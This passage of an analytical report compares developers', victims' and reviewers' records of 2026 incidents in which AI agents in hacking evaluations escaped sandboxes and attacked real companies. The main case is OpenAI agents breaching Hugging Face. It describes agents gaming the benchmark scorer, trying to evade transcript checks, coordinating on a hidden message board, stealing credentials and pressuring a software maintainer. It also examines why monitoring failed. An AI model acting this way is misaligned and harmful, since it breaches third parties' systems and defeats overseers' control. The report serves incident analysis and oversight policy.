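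The IIHS comparison shows how crash severity differs between the two kinds of record, but it doesn't match individual crashes to find the ones that companies missed. To do that, researchers would need dates and precise locations from both sources. The IIHS says the published reports leave out some road names, although other government crash databases include them. Even a successful match would not show whether a crash was reportable if the police could not find out on their own whether the automation was on, as in the Ford cases.

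### The industry's case on burden and confidentiality

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, wants NHTSA to end crash reporting for Level 2 systems. It argues that manufacturers do far more work than the number of reports suggests, because they must check every crash they hear about. From 2018 to 2022, companies sent the government about 18,000 claims and notices a year under older rules. Many did not involve automation, but they show how much material manufacturers have to review. By 2025, about half of new vehicles had a hands-on Level 2 system, so the work will grow.

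NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the current rules, down from 31,319 before the amendment. It attributes the fall partly to companies' experience with reporting, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation strongly disagrees that this experience has made reporting easier. NHTSA also expects 3,704 reports a year on driver-assistance systems. That is nearly six times the average annual number of Level 2 incidents up to the end of 2025, although the estimate may count updates as separate reports. The Alliance still thinks the estimate is too low.

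Most of the notices Ford reviews are irrelevant, which supports the industry's point about screening. But the NTSB's proposed alerts could reduce that work. If a car reported both the crash and the state of its automation, staff would have fewer ambiguous insurance claims to investigate, though manufacturers would have to pay for the new system.

The Alliance says that if Level 2 reporting ended, NHTSA would still have other sources, such as owners' complaints and the older reporting rules. NHTSA considers those rules inadequate. Under them, companies file only every three months, report deaths only if someone has alleged a defect, and do not identify which vehicles had automation. Ending Level 2 reporting would therefore remove the main national source of information about whether these systems were on in a crash.

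If the reporting continues, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants to shorten the 30-second window to 5 seconds, in line with a European rule. In 55 of NHTSA's Autopilot cases, drivers appeared to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. Forty-three of these crashes happened less than five seconds later. The other 12 might not have been reportable under the shorter window, even though confusion about the automation may have contributed to them.

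The order already allows companies to claim three items as business secrets: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details may deserve protection but argues that details of a crash on a public road rarely do. The IIHS would forbid companies from blacking out entire descriptions, which researchers use to identify defects. Companies could still remove a genuine trade secret from a description without hiding how the crash happened.

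## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 in the records of each party

OpenAI learned from the victim that its AI agents had broken into another company, much as Ford learned of one fatal crash from a post on an online forum. The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. It announced the break-in on 16 July 2026, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face and OpenAI each had records of the attack, and outside researchers later read many of OpenAI's, so we can compare what different parties recorded.

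The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox and switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to use the network only to install software packages through a program called Artifactory. They found weaknesses in Artifactory, reached the internet through it and eventually got into Hugging Face's production systems.

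Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) released a short statement on 21 July and later updated it. On 27 July, Hugging Face published a detailed post-mortem, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The security writer Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which examined the agents' conduct using OpenAI's records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

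### From the evaluation runs to OpenAI's finding

| Date | Event | Whose records show it |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations and launches tens of thousands of agents | OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet and start a message board inside Artifactory | OpenAI |
| 9 July | Agents take over a public coding sandbox on another company's cloud and use it as a base | Hugging Face |
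| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials on the internet and posts them on the board | OpenAI |
| 11 July | Agents read files on Hugging Face's production machines, then run their own commands there | Both |
| 12 July | Agents spread through Hugging Face's systems with administrator rights; many of their runs end | Both |
| 13 July | Last action that Hugging Face recovered, at 14:14 UTC | Hugging Face |
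| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which model was behind it | Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials and concludes that its agents were probably responsible | OpenAI |
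| 21 July | OpenAI announces its agents' role | OpenAI |

OpenAI's alert came eight days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face told the public. The tool had flagged unusual requests inside OpenAI's research systems, where agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had used, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after an attacker took them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

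Hugging Face's investigators had also found two other matching details, the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. It is unclear when they first noticed the name, but their evidence evidently included a clue to the developer that nobody had yet followed up. An agent identifier of the kind Chan proposes might have shortened the search, if the agents had left it in place.

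The fullest record of the attack was on OpenAI's own machines throughout. The agents' messages to each other were on a server OpenAI ran, and their transcripts included reasoning in which they recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's technical report says that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. According to its July statement, OpenAI had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off because the evaluation was meant to test hacking. That is a good reason to switch off safeguards that block hacking, but a much weaker reason to go without offline monitoring, which would not have blocked anything.

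OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes in Artifactory, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this around the same time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed Artifactory, a second alert led responders to evidence that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took that copy of Artifactory offline, and over the next day OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had built a new message board.

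Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the warning signs as ones that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. "Failed to act on" fits the June alert better, because the monitor raised an alert and people correctly identified what they saw. OpenAI says the significance of the message board was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for detection and response. GovAI's recommended figures for internal monitoring include how often reviewers escalate a real attack, which matters here because a test that checked only whether the monitor raised an alert would have counted 27 June as a success.

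OpenAI mentioned none of this in its statement of 21 July. It called the test environment "highly isolated", although responders had dealt with an administrator-level break-in there 16 days earlier. OpenAI described its findings as preliminary, and the people who wrote the statement may not yet have connected the two events. OpenAI set out the earlier break-ins on 5 August in a talk at the Black Hat security conference.

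Hugging Face responded faster than OpenAI. The agents got in on a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut them off on the Monday, a little over two days later, whereas OpenAI had not begun to do so after eight days. Hugging Face's own monitoring had trouble too. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the Italian IT firm noze's summary of the post-mortem, reports that several of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or put them together while the agents were still spreading. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

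### What each account adds, omits or contradicts

| | Hugging Face, 16 and 27 July | OpenAI, 21 July | OpenAI, 26 August | METR and Redwood, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | A "swarm" of sandboxes, later "the agent" | Not given | Describes agents one by one, with no total in its chapter on the attack | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 in the attack |
| Models | Unknown on 16 July | GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release model" | GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model not meant for release | About 95% the research model, about 5% GPT-5.6 Sol |
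| Motive | None given, later theft of test solutions | Theft of test solutions | Solving the test | Mainly learning how the test was marked |
| Communication | Commands and results sent through public services | Not mentioned | Message boards from May onwards | Over 70,000 messages and files |
| Detection | Its own AI-assisted monitoring | OpenAI's security team, "internally" | Alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | Outside the scope |
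| Evidence shown | Times and examples of commands | A summary | A dated account of each step, with counts of machines and credentials | Excerpts from messages and reasoning, and charts |

OpenAI's first statement is accurate about detection but easy to misread. Directly after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, it says that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", so a reader would naturally conclude that the team had noticed that attack. The August report shows that the team noticed different activity days later and needed Hugging Face's help to connect the two.

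OpenAI also revised its description of the second model. The July statement called it "pre-release", which suggests a future product. A week later, OpenAI said it was a research prototype never intended for release. Hugging Face's logs couldn't have shown the model's purpose, and Wijk and colleagues attribute the description to OpenAI, so we have only OpenAI's word for it.

Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. They also found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace quickly joined in. Some agents coordinated the others. One sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board during the periods when it was active.

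Hugging Face could not have seen that hundreds of agents were involved, because the planning took place on a server at OpenAI and many of the commands reached Hugging Face through one hijacked sandbox. Its summary therefore describes a single agent that changes tactics and works its way inwards, a fair reading of the logs it had. The difference matters to an investigator because one persistent agent would suggest a problem with that run, whereas hundreds joining within hours suggest a problem with how the model behaves when others ask it for help.

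Little of the agents' activity reached Hugging Face's logs. The company recovered about 17,600 actions, or around 25 for each of the 700 agents, while a single agent's transcript often ran to many millions of tokens. Much of each transcript concerned other work, such as attempts to fool the test, and some actions may have left no trace that Hugging Face could recover.

### Why the agents did it

The accounts contradict each other most clearly on motive. Hugging Face's post-mortem says that, as far as its investigators could infer, the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions instead of solving the problem. OpenAI's July statement says much the same, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marks the test.

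Wijk and colleagues begin their explanation with a flaw in the benchmark. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they worked out how to produce the correct flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked from records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face, so that they could get round this check. An answer key would have been of little use to them, because many were already confident that their task had no proper solution. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check.

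On this point they had better evidence than Hugging Face, because they could read what the agents wrote while deciding what to do. A server log contains the same entry whether an agent copies a file for its answers or for clues about marking. The explanation also fits the agents' earlier work on the scorer, which took up most of the message board before the attack. It is still a judgment about the main motive of several hundred agents, and some of them may well have been looking for the answers.

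In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI both gave the theft of solutions as the agent's motive, but their agreement adds little evidence. Hugging Face wrote its 16 July disclosure before the companies compared notes, and that disclosure offers no motive. OpenAI gave one on 21 July, and Hugging Face's post-mortem gave a similar one on 27 July. OpenAI says it contributed to the post-mortem, so Hugging Face's account may reflect OpenAI's interpretation. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the post-mortem, did add his own observation, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

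OpenAI's August report drew partly on the work of Wijk and colleagues, but its chapter on the attack still says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host "models, datasets, and solutions" relevant to their tasks. That could describe agents that wanted answers or agents that impossible tasks drove to attack the marking. The motive affects what OpenAI should fix. Hiding the answers better would help in the first case. In the second, OpenAI would do more good by removing the impossible tasks and training its models to report that a task cannot be done.

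### Where the two companies' records match

The timing agrees well. These are the daily totals of recovered actions in Hugging Face's post-mortem, as noze gives them, beside what Wijk and colleagues found in OpenAI's records:

| Date | Actions Hugging Face recovered | Activity in OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Agents work on ways to cheat the test |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Agents find credentials and try to get access to private datasets |
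| 11 July | 7,677 | Messages peak and hundreds of agents join the attack |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Many runs end and activity against Hugging Face falls |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Message board activity drops significantly by the end of the day |

Both sets of records put the peak on 11 July and a sharp fall on the 12th, and they agree on some individual events. In Hugging Face's timeline, according to noze, the agents used a stolen credential to gain administrator rights across several internal systems at 22:43 UTC on 11 July. In OpenAI's report, an agent read what appears to be the same credential shortly before midnight and used it around midnight. This agreement is better corroboration than the agreement on motive, because Hugging Face worked from its own logs and from files it recovered from the hijacked sandbox. It had already reported more than 17,000 recorded events on 16 July, so the total,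 at least, did not depend on OpenAI's help.

The attack's starting date depends on how the attack is defined. Hugging Face counts from 9 July, when agents took over the outside sandbox, and treats everything they did there as the first stage of a campaign against the company. In OpenAI's records, agents used that sandbox as a general route to the internet, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of their wider effort to cheat. On that reading, some of the 3,779 actions on 9 July were part of the incident but not yet part of the attack on Hugging Face.

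The three accounts describe the losses differently. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar benchmark. A post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, as reported in Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), lists three partial datasets, all from CyberGym. OpenAI's report describes two private CyberGym files and rows from private datasets, along with four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. The repositories don't contradict Hugging Face's claim, which covers only customer content. The datasets might be the same material counted in different ways, but confirming that would require comparing the file names.

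The accounts also seem to conflict over Hugging Face's code. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches. OpenAI reports that an agent modified a private repository and opened a draft pull request, but that the request was closed, the branch was deleted and the released software did not change. Noze also mentions a pull request, so Hugging Face probably meant that nothing unauthorised had survived.

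Hugging Face's records were intact but hard to read because the agents had disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets, such as passwords and keys, that Hugging Face could identify after decoding the traffic. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, on its own machines. It therefore interpreted the evidence against OpenAI's agents without help from an OpenAI model. This made the analysis more independent, though Hugging Face did not yet know who the attacker was and so could not have planned this benefit.

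### Six days inside OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and began work at its offices that evening. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps.

At first, OpenAI gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers could use this sample to study how the attackers behaved, but not to estimate what share of agents on the message board became attackers. On their third visit, they received 1,196 transcripts of ExploitGym runs that mentioned the board. The two sets overlap and contain about 1,300 transcripts in all, with the agents' unedited reasoning. OpenAI also supplied about 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files. Together, the entries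 made up roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus some that the researchers could not classify.

To check for missing transcripts, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They estimate that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. However, most transcripts had small pieces missing and some seem to have been cut short, so they estimate that they could read a bit over 90% of the activity. A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. For example, if they had traced 97 messages, the true share could plausibly have been from 91% to 99%.

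This check is itself a small reconciliation, but OpenAI held both records. It also covers only agents that wrote on the main board, and agents sometimes communicated elsewhere, including through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the communication within Artifactory, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine that estimate carefully. They could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and they saw no sign that it had. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained some false records, all small in scale as far as they could tell.

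The amount of text was a bigger obstacle than access. If the transcripts averaged three million tokens, a cautious guess given their description, one person reading 250 words a minute would need almost a hundred working years to read them all. Wijk and colleagues therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers could only spot-check.

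The researchers report that their AI readers made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they expect that others remain. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, so the report may be too charitable about the agents' deception or may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. Some misunderstandings lasted for weeks. Until the third visit, the researchers thought a name that appeared all over the board referred to a phase of a project, but it was usually the name of the agent that organised much of the work.

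The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it lied to them, and they worry that reading about agents that colluded might have made it more likely to collude too. They noticed no such case but are not confident that they would have. On the three-scale protocol described earlier, this review could not score above 1 overall, because the reading model and many of the agents it read about came from the same developer. It would have been useful to have another company's model check a sample of the same transcripts. Hugging Face's experience suggests that some commercial models might have refused, but one with public weights would probably have worked.

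### The terms and the objections to them

OpenAI set the dates the review could cover, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The agreement listed seven questions, covering the models, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the benchmark's role. OpenAI asked for the question about the benchmark. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into other systems, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were adequate. It also left out whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern and how training had produced it.

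As a result, the outside review covers the agents' actions in detail but includes almost nothing about OpenAI's. The alert of 27 June fell within the agreed dates, but the decision to let the run continue was a question about safeguards, so readers have only OpenAI's account of it. The notes that agents left in May and the break-in on 19 July fell outside the agreed dates. Fortune (2026) pointed out the narrow window in its coverage of the two August reports. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported the same day that, by OpenAI's own account, the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack.

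OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues' private report to the company contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so they paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the research model. Its comments also led to corrections and to changes in emphasis and tone. The researchers state in the public report that, apart from the redactions noted there, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This statement is a useful safeguard because the researchers could have withheld it, but readers still have to trust their judgment of what was important.

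Other critics focused on what nobody outside OpenAI had examined. Security specialists quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) said that OpenAI's report left open broader questions about the standards, controls and governance the industry should adopt. Noze had noted after the July post-mortem that independent forensic confirmation was still missing, because Hugging Face was a party to the incident. The August review did not provide that confirmation, as the extent of the break-in was outside its scope. Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the US computer crime law. Whatever the merits of a prosecution, investigators with legal powers could demand records that an invited reviewer can only request.

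Wijk and colleagues make a practical case for accepting the terms. The incident was still under investigation when they arrived, and OpenAI's staff answered their questions, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and raised the limits on how fast they could run their analysis. The reviewers took no payment apart from the credits. They call the exercise an excellent precedent. The two return visits support this view, because a company that wanted only a favourable quotation could have stopped after the first report. The review also found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack that they recognised as unethical, an unflattering finding that was not in OpenAI's first statement.

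Wijk and colleagues write that they were "consciously aware" that a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. METR had made a similar admission about its Frontier Risk Report. Any reviewer who depends on invitations has this problem, and even when a reviewer discloses it, readers cannot tell from the disclosure which passages would have been different.

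The two August reports came out on the same day. OpenAI had seen the report by Wijk and colleagues beforehand, but they had not seen OpenAI's. Their review did not set out to check OpenAI's claims or to compare its transcripts with Hugging Face's logs. The only time we know of that different companies compared their records was on 20 July, when staff at OpenAI and Hugging Face informally matched credentials, a server name and a storage account. This was enough to identify the attacker.

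Reconciling the records fully would mean checking the transcripts for each of Hugging Face's 17,600 actions, and Hugging Face's logs for the commands in the transcripts. This might reveal attackers that never used the message board. OpenAI would have missed them because it searched for transcripts that mentioned the board. The work would be laborious because OpenAI's transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers had to estimate those times. Both companies would also have to give the same reader access to their records.

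## Other incidents of 2026: who recorded them and when developers disclosed them

Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July 2026 led to OpenAI's disclosure and, less directly, to several others. Two days after OpenAI admitted its role, Anthropic began searching its old transcripts. On 27 July it told Irregular, a company that builds and runs hacking tests for several AI developers, what it had found. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case with OpenAI's models. Within another week, OpenAI, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had all made incidents public.

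An empty cell in this table means that the answer is unknown:

| Incident | Date of event | Who held the record | Developer learned | Affected party told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic | August, own review | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Anthropic | 24 July, own review | 27 July (two reached) | 30 July |
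| Google, three companies | May | | | | September |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | | | 10 September | |
| AISI's tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models | 25–28 July | AISI | OpenAI: 3 August, from AISI | GitHub: by 4 August | 4 August |
| OpenAI, website in Irregular's test | | Irregular | 29 July, from Irregular | | 4 August |
| Meta, one company | | | | | 5 August, through the press |
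| OpenAI, German-language wiki | | | | | Early September, through the press |

The dates for the incident involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, are less certain than the rest because they don't come from a published statement by OpenAI or the Australian government. If the dates are right, the government heard about the incident 12 weeks after it happened. They don't show who noticed it or how long OpenAI had known.

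### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

Anthropic found its incidents in its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day, it had identified three incidents, involving six runs. Anthropic had told Claude that Irregular's test environments had no internet connection, but they did, and Claude attacked real companies. In one incident, it took a company's credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. In the third, it broke into another company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

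Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. The public registry that hosted the malicious package had a record of it, because the registry's security software removed the package after about an hour. But Anthropic still had to tell the registry about the incident behind the package.

The search also missed an incident because, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the AI agents the company used to search the records quickly overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR's outside review, before the reviewers had read anything. They showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a third party's machine in January. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world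 attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model gained administrator access and viewed one person's private information, after trying eight times to abandon a task it could no longer complete.

Anthropic then began its wider search of 481 million transcripts, which included hacking tests, many unrelated evaluations, training environments and the logs of sub-agents. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, and the search found the four known incidents again but no others of similar or greater severity. Finding those four is a weak test of the method, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. Anthropic's statement also does not rule out milder incidents, and the result depends on Claude's judgment of transcripts of its own behavior.

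METR's investigation should be a better check. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that METR has eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The reviewers of the Hugging Face attack had only six days at OpenAI and a fixed range of dates. METR had apparently published no findings from this investigation by early November. Its 5 November report on Anthropic concerns the company's use of AI in research and is separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

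### Other developers' tests at Irregular

OpenAI learned of its case from the contractor. OpenAI (2026) says that its model broke into a real website whose name matched the fictional target's, then found and used credentials to operate the site. OpenAI gives no date for the event. Anthropic reported the same coincidence of names in one of its incidents, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that several customers' models targeted one real domain. The two developers' models therefore probably broke into the same site.

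The press reported Meta's incident before Meta disclosed it. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited unnamed people who said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta then confirmed an incident to Fortune (2026). It said in a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access. Meta did not say when the incident happened or how it had found out, and WUWM (2026) reported that the company would not disclose more about what the model had done. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) responded with a letter calling for US disclosure obligations covering such tests.

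The companies describe the cause differently. Meta blamed Irregular, whereas Anthropic described a misunderstanding with Irregular. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the companies had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. An outsider would need the contracts and the test settings to decide between these accounts.

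Even less is public about Google's case. Willison (2026) quotes a news report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran. Google confirmed this in September, three to five months later, but it is unclear when the company learned of it.

Irregular said in its August post that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not commented by then. Irregular may not have known about the Google case, since its audit was still running, or may have considered it a different matter.

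Irregular also wrote that the public disclosures were "not materially separate incidents" because they came from a single test scenario, although Anthropic had described three. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. He adds that an outside reader could not disprove anything in the post. The post does not include the total number of incidents. Irregular says it made sure the affected parties were told, but doesn't say when.

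The post gives one rate, fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations. Irregular argues that such rare events are hard to find in the logs of hacking tests, where most permitted activity looks like an attack. This is a fair point about monitors that look for hacking, but in tests that were supposed to have no internet access, it would have been enough to flag any connection to an outside address, whatever the agent did with it.

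### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's record is the closest of these to an independent log. AISI ran the agents on its own systems, kept and read the transcripts, and published the results. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour, reviewed all of them, and found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

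OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions, and Mythos 5 took the other 17. OpenAI's statement agrees with AISI's about the two, but this adds little evidence because OpenAI got the information from AISI. Anthropic published its own analysis of the 17, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October, alongside an independent report.

AISI was independent of both developers, but it had designed the test, so its report is also a self-report on its precautions. AISI acknowledges that it had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the runs, and that its general security monitoring caught the activity three days after it began. In August, AISI was arranging for METR to review the incident.

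The 8% rate (10 of 122 runs) does not measure how often these models would do such things in ordinary use. AISI had asked the agents to break into simulated networks and had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. It had also deliberately given them internet access without telling them how they could use it. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. The models are not commercially available in these configurations.

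The 8% also depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their combined 44. At Mythos 5's rate, all 122 runs would have produced about 26 with unsanctioned actions. One agent also left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the ten runs with unsanctioned actions carry less information than ten unconnected ones would.

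Anthropic's first review gives a much lower rate, six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to a real system, while AISI also counted failed attempts. Many of the runs Anthropic reviewed may also have had no working internet connection. For these reasons, the lower rate doesn't show that Claude behaved better in Anthropic's tests.

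### How long disclosure took

Where the dates are public, most of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident. Anthropic published six days after it identified its three incidents. OpenAI took six days after hearing from Irregular and one day after hearing from AISI. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents had gone unnoticed for about three to four months, and the January incident for at least six months. A legal deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would not have shortened these longer delays, but better monitoring might have.

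These cases may not be typical, because companies choose which dates to publish, and a company that waited months to disclose an incident has a good reason not to say when it found out. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters had reported it. OpenAI must therefore have known beforehand, but the table does not include the length of that delay.

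The average of the known delays is also likely to be too low, because the incidents that take longest to disclose are not yet public. Suppose ten incidents happen in January, and companies disclose five of them after one month and the other five after ten. A table compiled in June would list only the first five, with an average delay of one month, while the true average for all ten is five and a half months.

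The table can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen. Most of the disclosures came between 30 July and 5 August, but the dated events began in January, so the clustering reflects when companies started looking rather than a sudden rise in incidents. The two-record formula would not work here either, because one company's disclosure prompted the next company's search. We also don't know how many runs Meta's and Google's incidents came from.

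Other organisations have looked for such incidents and reported none. METR (2026) said on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic's initial scan missed an incident. The published cases don't show how many other incidents went unnoticed, or how many a developer noticed but did not disclose.

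## Laws and agreements on who may see the logs

In most of these incidents, the company chose what to disclose and when. Lawmakers can limit that choice by requiring companies to create logs, keep them, report incidents, or let outsiders inspect the records. These duties are separate, though people often confuse them. A company could log every action, keep the logs for years and report each incident on time without ever letting an outsider read a log. It could also open all its files to an inspector but have no record of the event in question.

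### Four duties in law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) covers all four duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lives. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 puts the same duty on organisations that use the system. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within ten days if someone died and two if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Article 21 lets an authority obtain the logs through a reasoned request.

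Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not require hash chains, signatures or a copy held outside the company. A provider could comply by keeping the log in a text file that its own administrator can edit, and an authority that later requested the log would have to trust that the file had not been changed. Until the provider has informed the authorities, Article 73 forbids it from altering the system in ways that could affect a later investigation, but this rule does not cover the log.

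Six months, the legal minimum, is also a short time to keep logs. Anthropic's incident of January 2026 went unnoticed for at least that long, so a company that deleted its logs after six months might have had no records left to search.

The high-risk rules have not taken effect yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

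Most of the agents in the 2026 incidents would fall outside these rules anyway, because a coding or hacking agent that a developer uses internally is not normally a high-risk system. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable of these models must document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Articles 91 and 92 let the European Commission demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts. None of these articles requires an automatic log of what the model's agents do.

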